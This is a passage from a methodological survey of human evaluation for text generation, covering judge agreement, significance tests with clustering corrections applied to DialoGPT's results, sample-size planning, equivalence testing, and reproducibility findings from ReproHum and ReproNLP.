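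One recommendation is to report correlation as well as agreement. If one judge is stricter than another, their ratings differ but still rise and fall together. In a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts rated from 1 to 4, kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.52. When two experts disagreed, one was consistently more generous. Gamma, a measure of correlation that compares how often two judges put items in the same order and in opposite orders, was 0.98.

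Gamma ignores ties, though, so it can make judges look more consistent than they are. Suppose a strict judge approves one text out of ten, and a lenient judge approves the same text and eight others. They agree on only two texts, but gamma is 1 because the judges never put two texts in opposite orders.

Correlation also helps less with pairwise judgements, because comparing texts already removes much of the difference between strict and lenient judges. If there are only two possible answers and both judges give each answer the same number of times, correlation equals Cohen's kappa. In that case, a high correlation can't reveal consistency that kappa misses, though the argument that people want different things still applies.

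The main objection to accepting low agreement is that the question may be badly worded. In PRIMEAPE, for example, tie rates on naturalness were very uneven, probably because judges understood the question differently. A researcher who attributes such differences to taste has no reason to fix the wording. *RankME* (2018) notes that researchers tend to blame inconsistent judgements on personal preference. It found that a better design, in which judges scored texts on a continuous scale and relative to each other, also reduced the inconsistency.

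Amidei and colleagues recommend using agreement in pilot studies to improve the guidelines, and they see no solid reason to trust an evaluation without any check of reliability. In one dataset of generated questions, they found correlations on "variety" so low that they advised caution with two of the six judges.

It makes little sense to require the same minimum agreement in every study. A kappa of 0.3 may be good enough for measuring which of two similar chatbots people prefer overall. But if judges agree well on relevance and hardly at all on informativeness, researchers need to re-examine the informativeness question before interpreting its results.

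### When judges agree for the wrong reason

High agreement does not show that judges measured the right thing. If a confident tone misleads all of them, they will agree on the wrong answer. Adding judges does not remove this shared bias, which the Spearman-Brown formula counts as part of the reliable signal.

Li and colleagues' work with an LLM judge shows that consistent answers are not necessarily correct. They prompted the model eight times about each pair of solutions and kept the pair if at least five answers matched. 85% of pairs met this threshold. In the separate test with graduate students, the model agreed with the human majority on only 62 of 95 pairs (65%).

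A better way to check for shared bias is to include pairs in which the more tempting text is clearly worse, such as a long, confident answer with a wrong date and a short, correct one. If most judges pick the wrong answer when asked which is more accurate, their agreement on other pairs is weak evidence that they are right.

### Combining the judges' answers

Researchers can take a majority vote for each pair, average the answers, or keep all of them. The table shows how these choices differ for three judges, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

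| Answers | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wins | Win | 1 |
| 2 wins, 1 loss | Win | 0.67 |
| 1 win, 2 ties | Tie | 0.67 |
| 1 win, 1 tie, 1 loss | None | 0.5 |
| 3 ties | Tie | 0.5 |

Majority vote works best when one answer is correct. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. On matters of taste, a majority vote discards the minority's preferences and can exaggerate the winning system's lead, as it probably did in Chen and colleagues' study.

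A majority can also be much more predictable than a single judge. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model that predicts the preferred report. That limit would be right if the experts all agreed on some pairs and guessed on the rest. But two experts would also agree about 71% of the time if 83% of experts favoured the same report in every pair. A model that always picked the favoured report would then match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Three answers per pair are too few to distinguish these two cases.

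Averaging gives every judge equal weight and works even when there is no majority. Another option is to have a third person settle disagreements. Ma and colleagues did this when they built their test set, for which two people judged, among other things, whether an author's reply addressed a reviewer's complaint. This suits questions with a fairly definite answer better than questions of taste, where the third person's opinion is only one more preference.

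Keeping every judge's answer makes it possible to distinguish a pair that divides people from a pair that nobody can tell apart. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* argues that reducing judgements to a single truth is a mistake because many language tasks have more than one correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that this loss affects reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. They trained one on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when people agreed on the winner and still 1.34 when they held strong opposite preferences. Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at recognising the pairs that divided people.

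Readers can learn little about a single pair from even the full set of answers if only three people judged it. Three judges will split two to one 75% of the time if the public is evenly divided, and 27% of the time if nine people in ten prefer the same text. Collecting ten or more answers for a small sample of pairs would give a much better idea of how divided people are.

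## When is a difference in wins significant, and how many judgements does it take?

A system that wins 54 of 100 decisive judgements may be better than its opponent, or it may be equally good and have had a lucky sample. Three figures help us judge how seriously to take the lead.

- The **standard error** is the typical distance between a study's result and the true value, due to sampling chance. For a win rate near one half, based on n independent decisive judgements, it is about 0.5 / √n. That is 5 percentage points for 100 judgements, and halving it takes 400.
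- A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. It usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, which here gives 44% to 64%.
- The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least this far from one half, in either direction, if the true win rate were exactly one half. Here it is 0.48.

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 means that equally good systems would produce a gap in wins at least as large as the one observed in 4% of studies, not that there is a 4% chance that the systems are equally good.

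### The sign test

The simplest test treats each decisive judgement as a coin toss. Researchers leave out ties, count the wins and losses, and calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Eight or more heads come up in 56 of them, and eight or more tails in another 56, so 8 wins and 2 losses give p = 112 / 1,024 = 0.11. Nine wins out of ten would give p = 0.02.

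For larger numbers, a short formula is accurate enough:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses).

The lead is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the DialoGPT study, the version with MMI re-ranking had 2,978 wins, 241 ties and 2,781 losses against human replies on human-likeness. So z = 197 / √5,759 = 2.60, and p is about 0.009.

### The bootstrap, and what the DialoGPT team did

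Zhang and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, the resampling method that also gives a confidence interval for kappa. When applied to single judgements, it draws 6,000 of them for each new sample and subtracts the share of losses from the share of wins. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 differences, and their standard deviation is the standard error. The p-value is twice the share of differences that fall on the other side of zero from the original result.

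One can predict the outcome by hand by scoring a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The average score is 197 / 6,000 = 0.033, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.979, so 6,000 independent judgements give a standard error of 0.979 / √6,000 = 0.0126. The 95% interval is then 0.008 to 0.058, and p is 0.009.

*DialoGPT* reports a standard error of 0.0127, an interval of 0.0081 to 0.0578 and a p-value of 0.0094. These figures match a calculation that treats the 6,000 judgements as independent, which shows that the team's test did the same. But three judges compared the replies for each of 2,000 items, and people who read the same two replies will often give the same answer for the same reason.

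### Clustering

Judgements about the same item tend to resemble each other, which is one form of *clustering*. If one reply is obviously better, the second and third judges mostly repeat what the first has already shown. With m judges per item and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the variance of the average is larger than for independent judgements by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

known as the *design effect*. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor.

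The DialoGPT team did not publish the individual answers, so nobody can calculate ρ from the paper. A value of 0.3 is plausible, since Qin and colleagues' judges had a kappa of 0.32 on similar replies. The design effect would then be 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, making the 6,000 judgements equivalent to 3,750 independent ones. The table shows the human-likeness result for several values of ρ.

| Correlation within items | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead | p |
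|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0126 | 0.008 to 0.058 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0138 | 0.006 to 0.060 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.0160 | 0.001 to 0.064 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0179 | −0.002 to 0.068 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.0219 | −0.010 to 0.076 | 0.13 |

The lead stays significant up to a correlation of about 0.38. Above that, the data no longer rule out that the model and the Reddit users were equal on this question.

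Judgements by the same person can also resemble each other, for example if that person always picks the shorter text. This correlation is usually much weaker, but it can still matter because each judge may answer dozens or hundreds of questions. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic preferences with 65 participants, calculates that a correlation of only 0.05 between the same person's choices, with 24 choices per person, would make standard errors 47% larger.

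*DialoGPT* does not report how many workers took part. If 100 workers each gave 60 judgements per question, with a correlation of 0.01 within each worker, the design effect from workers alone would be 1 + 59 × 0.01 = 1.59, about the same as from items. A correlation this small means that the workers' personal win rates for the model have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Accounting for clustering by both worker and item would raise p to about 0.08.

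Groups can be larger still. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who judge chatbot answers often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. It is still unknown how strongly this makes their judgements correlate.

Clustering can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the same prompts recur many times. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 chatbot responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main results still held in a test that took the prompts into account. The data were model responses, but the same arithmetic applies to human judgements.

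### How to allow for it

The easiest remedy is to average the judges' scores for each item before computing the standard error. The DialoGPT team could have calculated 2,000 item averages and divided their standard deviation by √2,000. Any agreement between judges makes those averages more spread out, which increases the standard error without anyone having to guess ρ.

Researchers can also bootstrap whole items, as they would for kappa. Each new sample then contains 2,000 items, each with its three judgements, instead of 6,000 separate judgements.

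The right unit to resample may be larger than an item. In *Video2World* (2026), people compared interactive worlds that coding agents had built from videos, and several comparisons could come from the same video. The study therefore resampled whole videos, each with all its comparisons and judges. Its 243 judgements came from only 37 videos. The researchers note that their intervals apply to this particular group of judges, because they did not resample the judges.

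Researchers can account for both sources of clustering with a *pigeonhole bootstrap*, which the statistician Art Owen described in 2007. It draws items and judges separately, then uses the drawn judges' answers on the drawn items. This works best if most judges have seen most items.

A *mixed-effects model* is more flexible. For a decisive judgement by one judge about one item, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + u + v.

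Here p is the probability that system A wins, μ is A's overall advantage, u is an adjustment for the item, and v is an adjustment for the judge. Researchers fit the model to estimate how widely the adjustments vary, then test whether μ differs from zero. The model can handle judges who have seen different items, and researchers can add a term for position. But with only five judges, the estimate of how much judges vary is based on just five people, so the standard error of μ's estimate is unreliable.

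This step is still needed after correcting for position bias. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a way to correct rankings for answer order, also groups the judgements by prompt when it calculates standard errors. The order correction removes a distortion in the estimated preferences, but without the grouping the results would still look more precise than they are.

### Eighteen tests at once

The DialoGPT paper reports six comparisons on three questions each, or 18 tests. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%. The three questions got very similar answers, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

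The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% or less, even when the tests are related. The table applies it to the six tests against human replies. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 within items.

| System and question | Who led | p in *DialoGPT* | p with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
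| Plain model, relevance | Human | 0.0552 | 0.12 |
| Plain model, informativeness | Human | below 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Plain model, human-likeness | Human | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| MMI variant, relevance | Model | 0.0005 | 0.0048 |
| MMI variant, informativeness | Model | 0.0009 | 0.0076 |
| MMI variant, human-likeness | Model | 0.0094 | 0.040 |

Contrary to the paper's appendix, the plain model differed significantly from human replies on everything except relevance. On human-likeness, for example, the interval for the model's deficit runs from 2.6 to 7.6 points. The human lead on informativeness and human-likeness remains significant after both corrections.

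The evidence for the surprising result, that the MMI variant beat real people, is weaker. On human-likeness, the result misses the Bonferroni threshold even with the published p-value. When the test accounts for clustering, it misses the threshold on all three questions.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary, though. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 18, the second with 0.05 / 17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With the clustered p-values, the MMI variant's lead is significant on relevance (0.0048 against a threshold of 0.0071) and narrowly on informativeness (0.0076 against 0.0083), but not on human-likeness (0.040 against 0.01).

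So the claim that judges found the MMI variant's text more human than text written by people is the least secure of the three. The variant's other two leads look real if the correlation is about 0.3 and workers' habits add little variance.

A team that cares mainly about one comparison can avoid most of this by naming it as the main test before collecting data. It should also fix the number of judgements in advance. If researchers run the test after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

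### How many judgements are enough?

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80% or 90%.

The required number follows from the standard error. Let δ be the preference margin, so that δ is 0.06 for a win rate of 56%. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. Results vary around the true win rate, and 90% of them lie above a point 1.28 standard errors below it. For 90% power, the true margin therefore has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

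δ = 3.24 × 0.5 / √n, so n = 2.63 / δ².

Wilson Lee gives this formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*. For a 56% win rate it requires 731 decisive judgements. If 20% of answers are ties, the study needs about 914 judgements in total. For 80% power, the constant 2.63 becomes 1.96. In the table below, the last column is the second column multiplied by 1.6 to account for clustering.

| True win rate, ties dropped | 90% power | 80% power | 90% power, three judges per item, correlation 0.3 |
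|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 | 4,900 | 10,520 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 784 | 1,683 |
| 56% | 731 | 545 | 1,169 |
| 60% | 263 | 196 | 421 |
| 70% | 66 | 49 | 105 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. The MMI variant's 51.7% on human-likeness is 1.7 points above an even split, and detecting that margin with 90% power would take about 9,000 independent decisive judgements. The study had 5,759, and they were not independent.

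Small studies also exaggerate the significant differences they find. With 100 decisive judgements, a system needs at least 61 wins for p to fall below 0.05 on the sign test. If the better system's true win rate is 55%, any significant result in its favour will overstate that rate by at least 6 percentage points.

### Where the margin comes from

The formula requires a margin before the study begins, and Lee suggests getting one from a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. The figure of 731 comes from an example in which a system wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements. The 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot barely narrows down the margin. A pilot can show that one system is far ahead, but for a close contest it makes more sense to choose the smallest margin worth detecting and plan for that.

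Lee studied 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgements, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for which people also compared models' answers.

| | Margin on Chatbot Arena | Judgements needed | Margin on MT-Bench | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest tenth of pairs, upper limit | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| Closest quarter, upper limit | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
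| Median pair | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

Most of these contests were easy to decide, partly because they often paired a strong model with a weak one. The hard cases, with margins of 10 points or less, were six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%). Their median margins were 7.2 points for Arena and 3.7 for MT-Bench, which would take 506 and 1,878 judgements respectively to detect. Researchers who compare a new model with its immediate predecessor are more likely to face margins this small. The exact limits are uncertain with so few pairs, and the paper's separate analysis of ties puts the Arena figure in the first row at 13.3 points.

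Lee argues that a fixed set of questions like MT-Bench produces wider margins and so needs fewer judgements. The figures in the table weakly suggest the opposite. Pairs of models that appear on both sites support the claim better, because their win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. A fixed set may therefore be more efficient, but its result applies to those questions and may not hold for what ordinary users ask.

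Choosing prompts strategically helps only a little. Lee proves that if all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing judgements among them does substantially better than sampling prompts in their natural proportions. In a replay of MT-Bench data, screening for informative questions beforehand raised average statistical power only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

### Why clustering looked harmless on Chatbot Arena

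Lee checked whether judgements of the same prompt were correlated, and found that allowing for this hardly changed the standard errors. The median ratio between standard errors with and without the adjustment was 1.000. This is expected because over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models had only one judgement, and with one judgement per prompt (m = 1) the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation.

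The check is therefore no reason for confidence in a study with three judges per item. It did not cover MT-Bench, where several people judged the same question, or repeat votes by the same Arena user.

For a 55% win rate with three judges per item, a correlation of 0.3 raises the required number of judgements from about 1,050 to 1,680, which is expensive but possible. Another table in the paper puts the number at more than 10,000 for a correlation of just 0.001, but that calculation treats all the judgements as one cluster, as if everyone had judged the same prompt.

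### Counting people, and simulating the study

If each person makes several choices, a cautious planner can count people instead of choices. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used this approach to study whether people preferred a personalised assistant's response. The researchers calculated that 32 participants would give 80% power to detect a preference of about 74%, and recruited 34. The observed preference was only 62%, which would require about 136 people by the same method. The researchers sensibly treated the result as descriptive. Counting each person once is too pessimistic if each person's choices are only loosely related, because several choices then provide more information than one.

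Complicated designs may have no simple formula for sample size. Researchers can instead simulate the whole study many times with an assumed difference and count how often they reach the right conclusion. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated 24 systems, with 30 comparisons per person in random order. It defined power as the probability of recovering the correct ranking, and 80 participants were enough to reach 90%. The real study had 106 participants and 3,180 judgements. A simulation should include variation between items and between judges, because its results depend on its assumptions.

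### More items or more judges per item?

With a fixed number of judgements, it is better to use more items with fewer judgements on each, because this reduces the design effect. The table shows four ways to divide 6,000 judgements, again with a correlation of 0.3 within items.

| Judges per item | Items | Design effect | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1.0 | 6,000 |
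| 3 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 2.2 | 2,727 |
| 10 | 600 | 3.7 | 1,622 |

Adding judges to the same items also has a limited benefit. With 2,000 items, even an unlimited number of judges per item would give no more precision than 2,000 / 0.3 = 6,667 independent judgements, because the result would still depend on which items happened to be sampled.

The DialoGPT team had about 6,000 conversations in its test set, so it could have collected the same number of judgements by using nearly all the conversations, with one judge for each. Its standard errors would then have been roughly as small as the ones it published.

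When items are expensive, it is more efficient to have more judges per item. If a new item costs c times as much as one more judgement, the most efficient number of judges per item is √(c(1 − ρ) / ρ). With ρ = 0.3, this is about 1.5 when the costs are equal and about 3 when an item costs four times as much. Reddit prompts cost almost nothing, but tasks may be expensive if a professional has to write them.

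Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this choice on translations that professional translators had marked for errors. They simulated repeated studies by sampling from the real ratings, and checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in a second. One rating on each of n documents was consistently more stable than two ratings on each of n/2. They also recommend having the same person rate all the systems' translations of a document, as a pairwise comparison already does for its two outputs. This roughly doubled stability in the English-to-German data. Their judges were experienced, so a second rating per document may help more with untrained crowd workers.

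Other work recommends many more judges per item, but mostly for purposes other than counting wins. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two models that try to reproduce human ratings, such as how toxic a comment is. Collecting up to 100 ratings per item could be better than adding items when measuring how far each model was from the average human rating. More items with fewer ratings each worked better when counting the items on which one model was closer than the other. Small errors in an item's average rating change the measured distance but often don't change which model is closer.

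In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with categorical data. Comparing models by accuracy usually worked best with about one rating per item, while measures that use the whole spread of human opinion usually needed more than ten. A win rate is an average of single judgements, so it should not need many judges per item, but a study of how divided people are about each pair does.

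### Enough different people

Spreading judgements over thousands of items does not help much if the same few people judge them all. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an analysis ignores the habits that judges carry from one item to the next. They used 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 judges had rated for safety to simulate comparisons between an ideal model and a slightly worse one.

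In one version, they drew new judges for every item, as if nobody had rated more than one. In the other, they drew one set of judges and kept it for all the items. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the lowest p-value was 0.019 in the first version and 0.045 in the second, so the first version overstated the evidence.

They found a larger effect in a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch together with its judges, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The simulations measured how well models match human labels, so the exact numbers do not apply to pairwise preferences, but the reason for the effect does.

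Pandita and colleagues recommend more judges per item. For a win rate, dividing the items among more people may work about as well, because it reduces the influence of any one person's habits without having several people judge the same item.

Newer results also support spreading the budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. In all 15 budget settings, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but the second improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt that favours more items when the budget is large, though only under particular assumptions about the comparisons.

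Using only one judge per item makes it impossible to measure agreement. A practical compromise is to use one judge for most items and three or more for a random subset. The subset also provides an estimate of ρ for planning the next study.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A study with too few judgements can miss a real difference. If a system wins 52 of 100 decisive judgements, p is 0.76, but the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 62%, so the systems could be equal or either could be well ahead.

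To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a range of win rates that are too close to 50% to matter, such as 48% to 52%. Then they test whether the data rule out a win rate of 48% or lower, and whether they rule out one of 52% or higher, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen range.

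The intervals below for the DialoGPT results count each tie as half a win and assume a correlation of 0.3 within items.

| Comparison and question | Win rate | 90% interval | Different from 50% (p < 0.05)? | Within 2 points of 50%? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vs larger model, human-likeness | 50.1% | 48.8% to 51.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain model vs human, relevance | 48.8% | 47.5% to 50.1% | No | Not shown | Yes |
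| MMI variant vs human, human-likeness | 51.6% | 50.3% to 53.0% | Yes | Not shown | Yes |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the first supports the claim that the systems are within 2 points of equality. The third is significant but still just inside the 3-point range, so a difference can be detectable and yet too small to matter. Researchers have to choose the range before they see the data, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that fits.

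Showing that two systems are equal takes about as many judgements as finding a difference. If the systems are equal and there are no ties, it takes about 2.71 / Δ² independent judgements to have 90% power to show that the win rate is within Δ of one half. That is roughly 1,080 judgements for a margin of 5 percentage points and 6,800 for 2 points.

The corrections for clustering and multiple tests apply here too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much LLM judges' verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, ran ordinary tests and equivalence-style tests against a declared threshold, and used Holm's method to correct for multiple tests within each set of four. It also grouped its 25 models by vendor when calculating standard errors, because models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. That left only eight groups, so it widened its intervals to allow for the small number.

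## What do papers report, and can their results be repeated?

Most papers leave out details that readers would need in order to check or repeat a human evaluation. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked for 20 such details in 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In all of them, people evaluated longer generated texts, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. The most common number of details reported was seven, and no paper reported all 20. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expect most papers to report 15 or 16, and only five reported more than 13.

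| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Instructions for the judges | 52% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Code or a picture of the judging page | 28% |
| Entry requirements for judges | 14% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
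| Removal of unreliable answers | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The five people who read the papers counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, however vague, so the real gaps in reporting are probably larger. But some omissions are harmless. For example, a paper may not mention removed answers because there were none.

The median study had three judges and 170 items. Among papers with more than one judge, 51% reported how much the judges agreed. Only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparison, so these figures describe human evaluation in general.

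A study of that size can detect only fairly large differences. If each of 170 items gets one decisive judgement, the study has 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 61%, but misses a true win rate of 55% about three times in four.

### Has reporting improved?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period, 2018 to 2025, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. In just over half of the tasks, people judged a model's output. Most of the others produced datasets. On a test set of 41 papers, Gemini's answers matched the final human answers about as well as two people's answers matched each other.

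The table covers all the tasks. The agreement row is calculated from the published counts.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions complete enough to repeat the task | 20% | 40% |
| Total number of judges or annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Pay, or the fact that the work was unpaid | 37% | 63% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| An agreement measure | 34% | 42% |
| Number of people per item | 69% | 63% |
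| Filtering of the collected answers | 28% | 24% |

Papers reported most details more often over time, but they reported two of these seven less often. The share of tasks done by crowd workers fell from 47% to 25%, while the share done by people with specialist knowledge rose from 19% to 37%.

Throughout the period, papers documented model evaluations less fully than dataset building. Papers on model evaluations more often left out who the judges were, what they earned, and how researchers trained them and checked their work, possibly because a dataset is the main product of its paper, while a human evaluation may fill only a few paragraphs near the end.

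In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences in the field, introduced a checklist that asks about human annotation. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The slowdown might have happened anyway, so it doesn't prove that the checklist failed. But authors fill in such checklists themselves, and Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check the answers.

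### More LLM judges, and more need for good human comparisons

LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of text-generation papers before 2023. According to Yang and colleagues, 46% of papers in 2025 used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of all papers that year compared the two, or about a third of the papers that used an LLM judge.

After adjusting for year, topic and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so researchers are not simply replacing people with models.

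Of 433 papers that used both human and LLM judges, 179 did not compare their answers. About three quarters of those 179 could easily have done so, because they had asked people and the LLM about at least one of the same qualities. In papers that did report a comparison, LLM judges followed human opinion fairly well on overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

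Human comparisons matter more when researchers use them to check an LLM judge, because a mistake can then affect every later study that relies on that judge, rather than one result as in an ordinary human evaluation.

Random errors by the human judges make it harder to find the better LLM judge. Suppose one LLM picks the text that most people prefer on 90% of pairs and another does so on 70%. If the human answers used to check them match the majority preference 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the first LLM will agree with those answers on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs and the second on 62%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. With 170 pairs, each agreement rate also has a margin of error of about 7 points.

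Biases that people and the LLM share, such as a preference for long answers, are worse because they make the LLM judge look better than it is.

An LLM judge can also agree with people on most pairs and still favor a system that people don't favor overall. Suppose people prefer system A on 50 of 100 pairs and system B on the other 50. The judge agrees with them on 80 pairs but picks A on the other 20, where people picked B. A now wins 70 to 30, although people had no overall preference. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's win rates with people's, as well as the individual answers.

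Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when researchers used human judgements to check an LLM. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, argue that repeating any evaluation should support the same conclusions, and that this matters most when the evaluation is used to check other methods.

### How many evaluations can anyone repeat?

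In the *ReproHum* project, more than 20 partner labs repeat published human evaluations. The *ReproHum* page of CiTIUS, one of the research centres involved, describes a plan for more than 50 coordinated reproduction attempts.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report that only 13% of papers had obtainable information and low enough barriers to be candidates for the project's repeats. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information, without help from the original researchers.

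All but one of the experiments the team then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. Labs in the project have found errors in code, faults in the page that collects answers, unjustified removal of judges or answers, and mistakes in the published results. The team dropped its plan to copy the experiments as they were and decided to standardise each one before having two labs repeat it.

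The later repeats also allowed small differences from the original. If a detail was missing, the organisers and labs agreed on a sensible substitute, and both labs used it. This makes the test more useful in one way, because a result that depends on an unreported layout detail has little value.

Repeating a study can also reveal problems that its results don't show. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), a lab repeated an evaluation of fluency, then varied it by using a broader group of people, the same people at different times, and a different definition of fluency. The lab concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task was probably ambiguous.

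### How far did the results move?

The labs reported many of their results through ReproNLP, a series of shared exercises in repeating evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight repeats of six experiments. The last column below shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original study.

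| What the judges did | Judges in each repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the best and worst of four summaries for informativeness | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Picked the paraphrase closer in meaning to the original | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Picked the better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Rated the readability of questions and answers for children from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
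| Rated from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Said whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. In the readability study, average ratings fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale, but the ranking of the three sources stayed the same. But in the study of rewritten sentences, the system that ranked first with 90 points fell to last with 46.

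A repeat of the study of scientific definitions did not reproduce its main result. In the original study, both judges found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Each study had only two judges, so one person's idea of an error can greatly change the results.

The comparison of two summarisers is closest to the evaluations described in earlier sections. Judges gave the better summary rank 1 and the other rank 2, or both rank 1 for a tie. The published average ranks therefore imply these results for the system that won the original study:

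| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| First repeat | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Second repeat | 46% | 5% | 49% |

The original study had only about 65 judgements on this question. If the systems were equally good and the judgements independent, a lead at least that large would arise about one time in eight. The original result was therefore weak, and the reversal in the second repeat isn't surprising. The jump in ties in the first repeat is more surprising, because the instructions allowed a tie only for identical summaries. The judges may have used ties more freely, or they may have seen more identical pairs.

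Belz and colleagues also used language models to judge the three experiments where a repeat contradicted the original. The models agreed with the original on the summaries and the scientific definitions, but gave no clear result on the rewritten sentences. Belz and colleagues warn that a human study can disagree with the models without being faulty, since its judges may be an unusual group. The reasoning could also become circular if researchers use LLM judges to decide which human study to trust, then use that study to show that LLM judges are trustworthy.

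The 2025 round was probably the last. All the teams that took part already belonged to ReproHum.

### Did comparisons hold up better than ratings?

On average, the results could be repeated, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Belz and colleagues use a coefficient of variation, corrected for small samples, to measure how much scores vary between an original study and its repeats. The coefficient is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. They call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and higher values poor.

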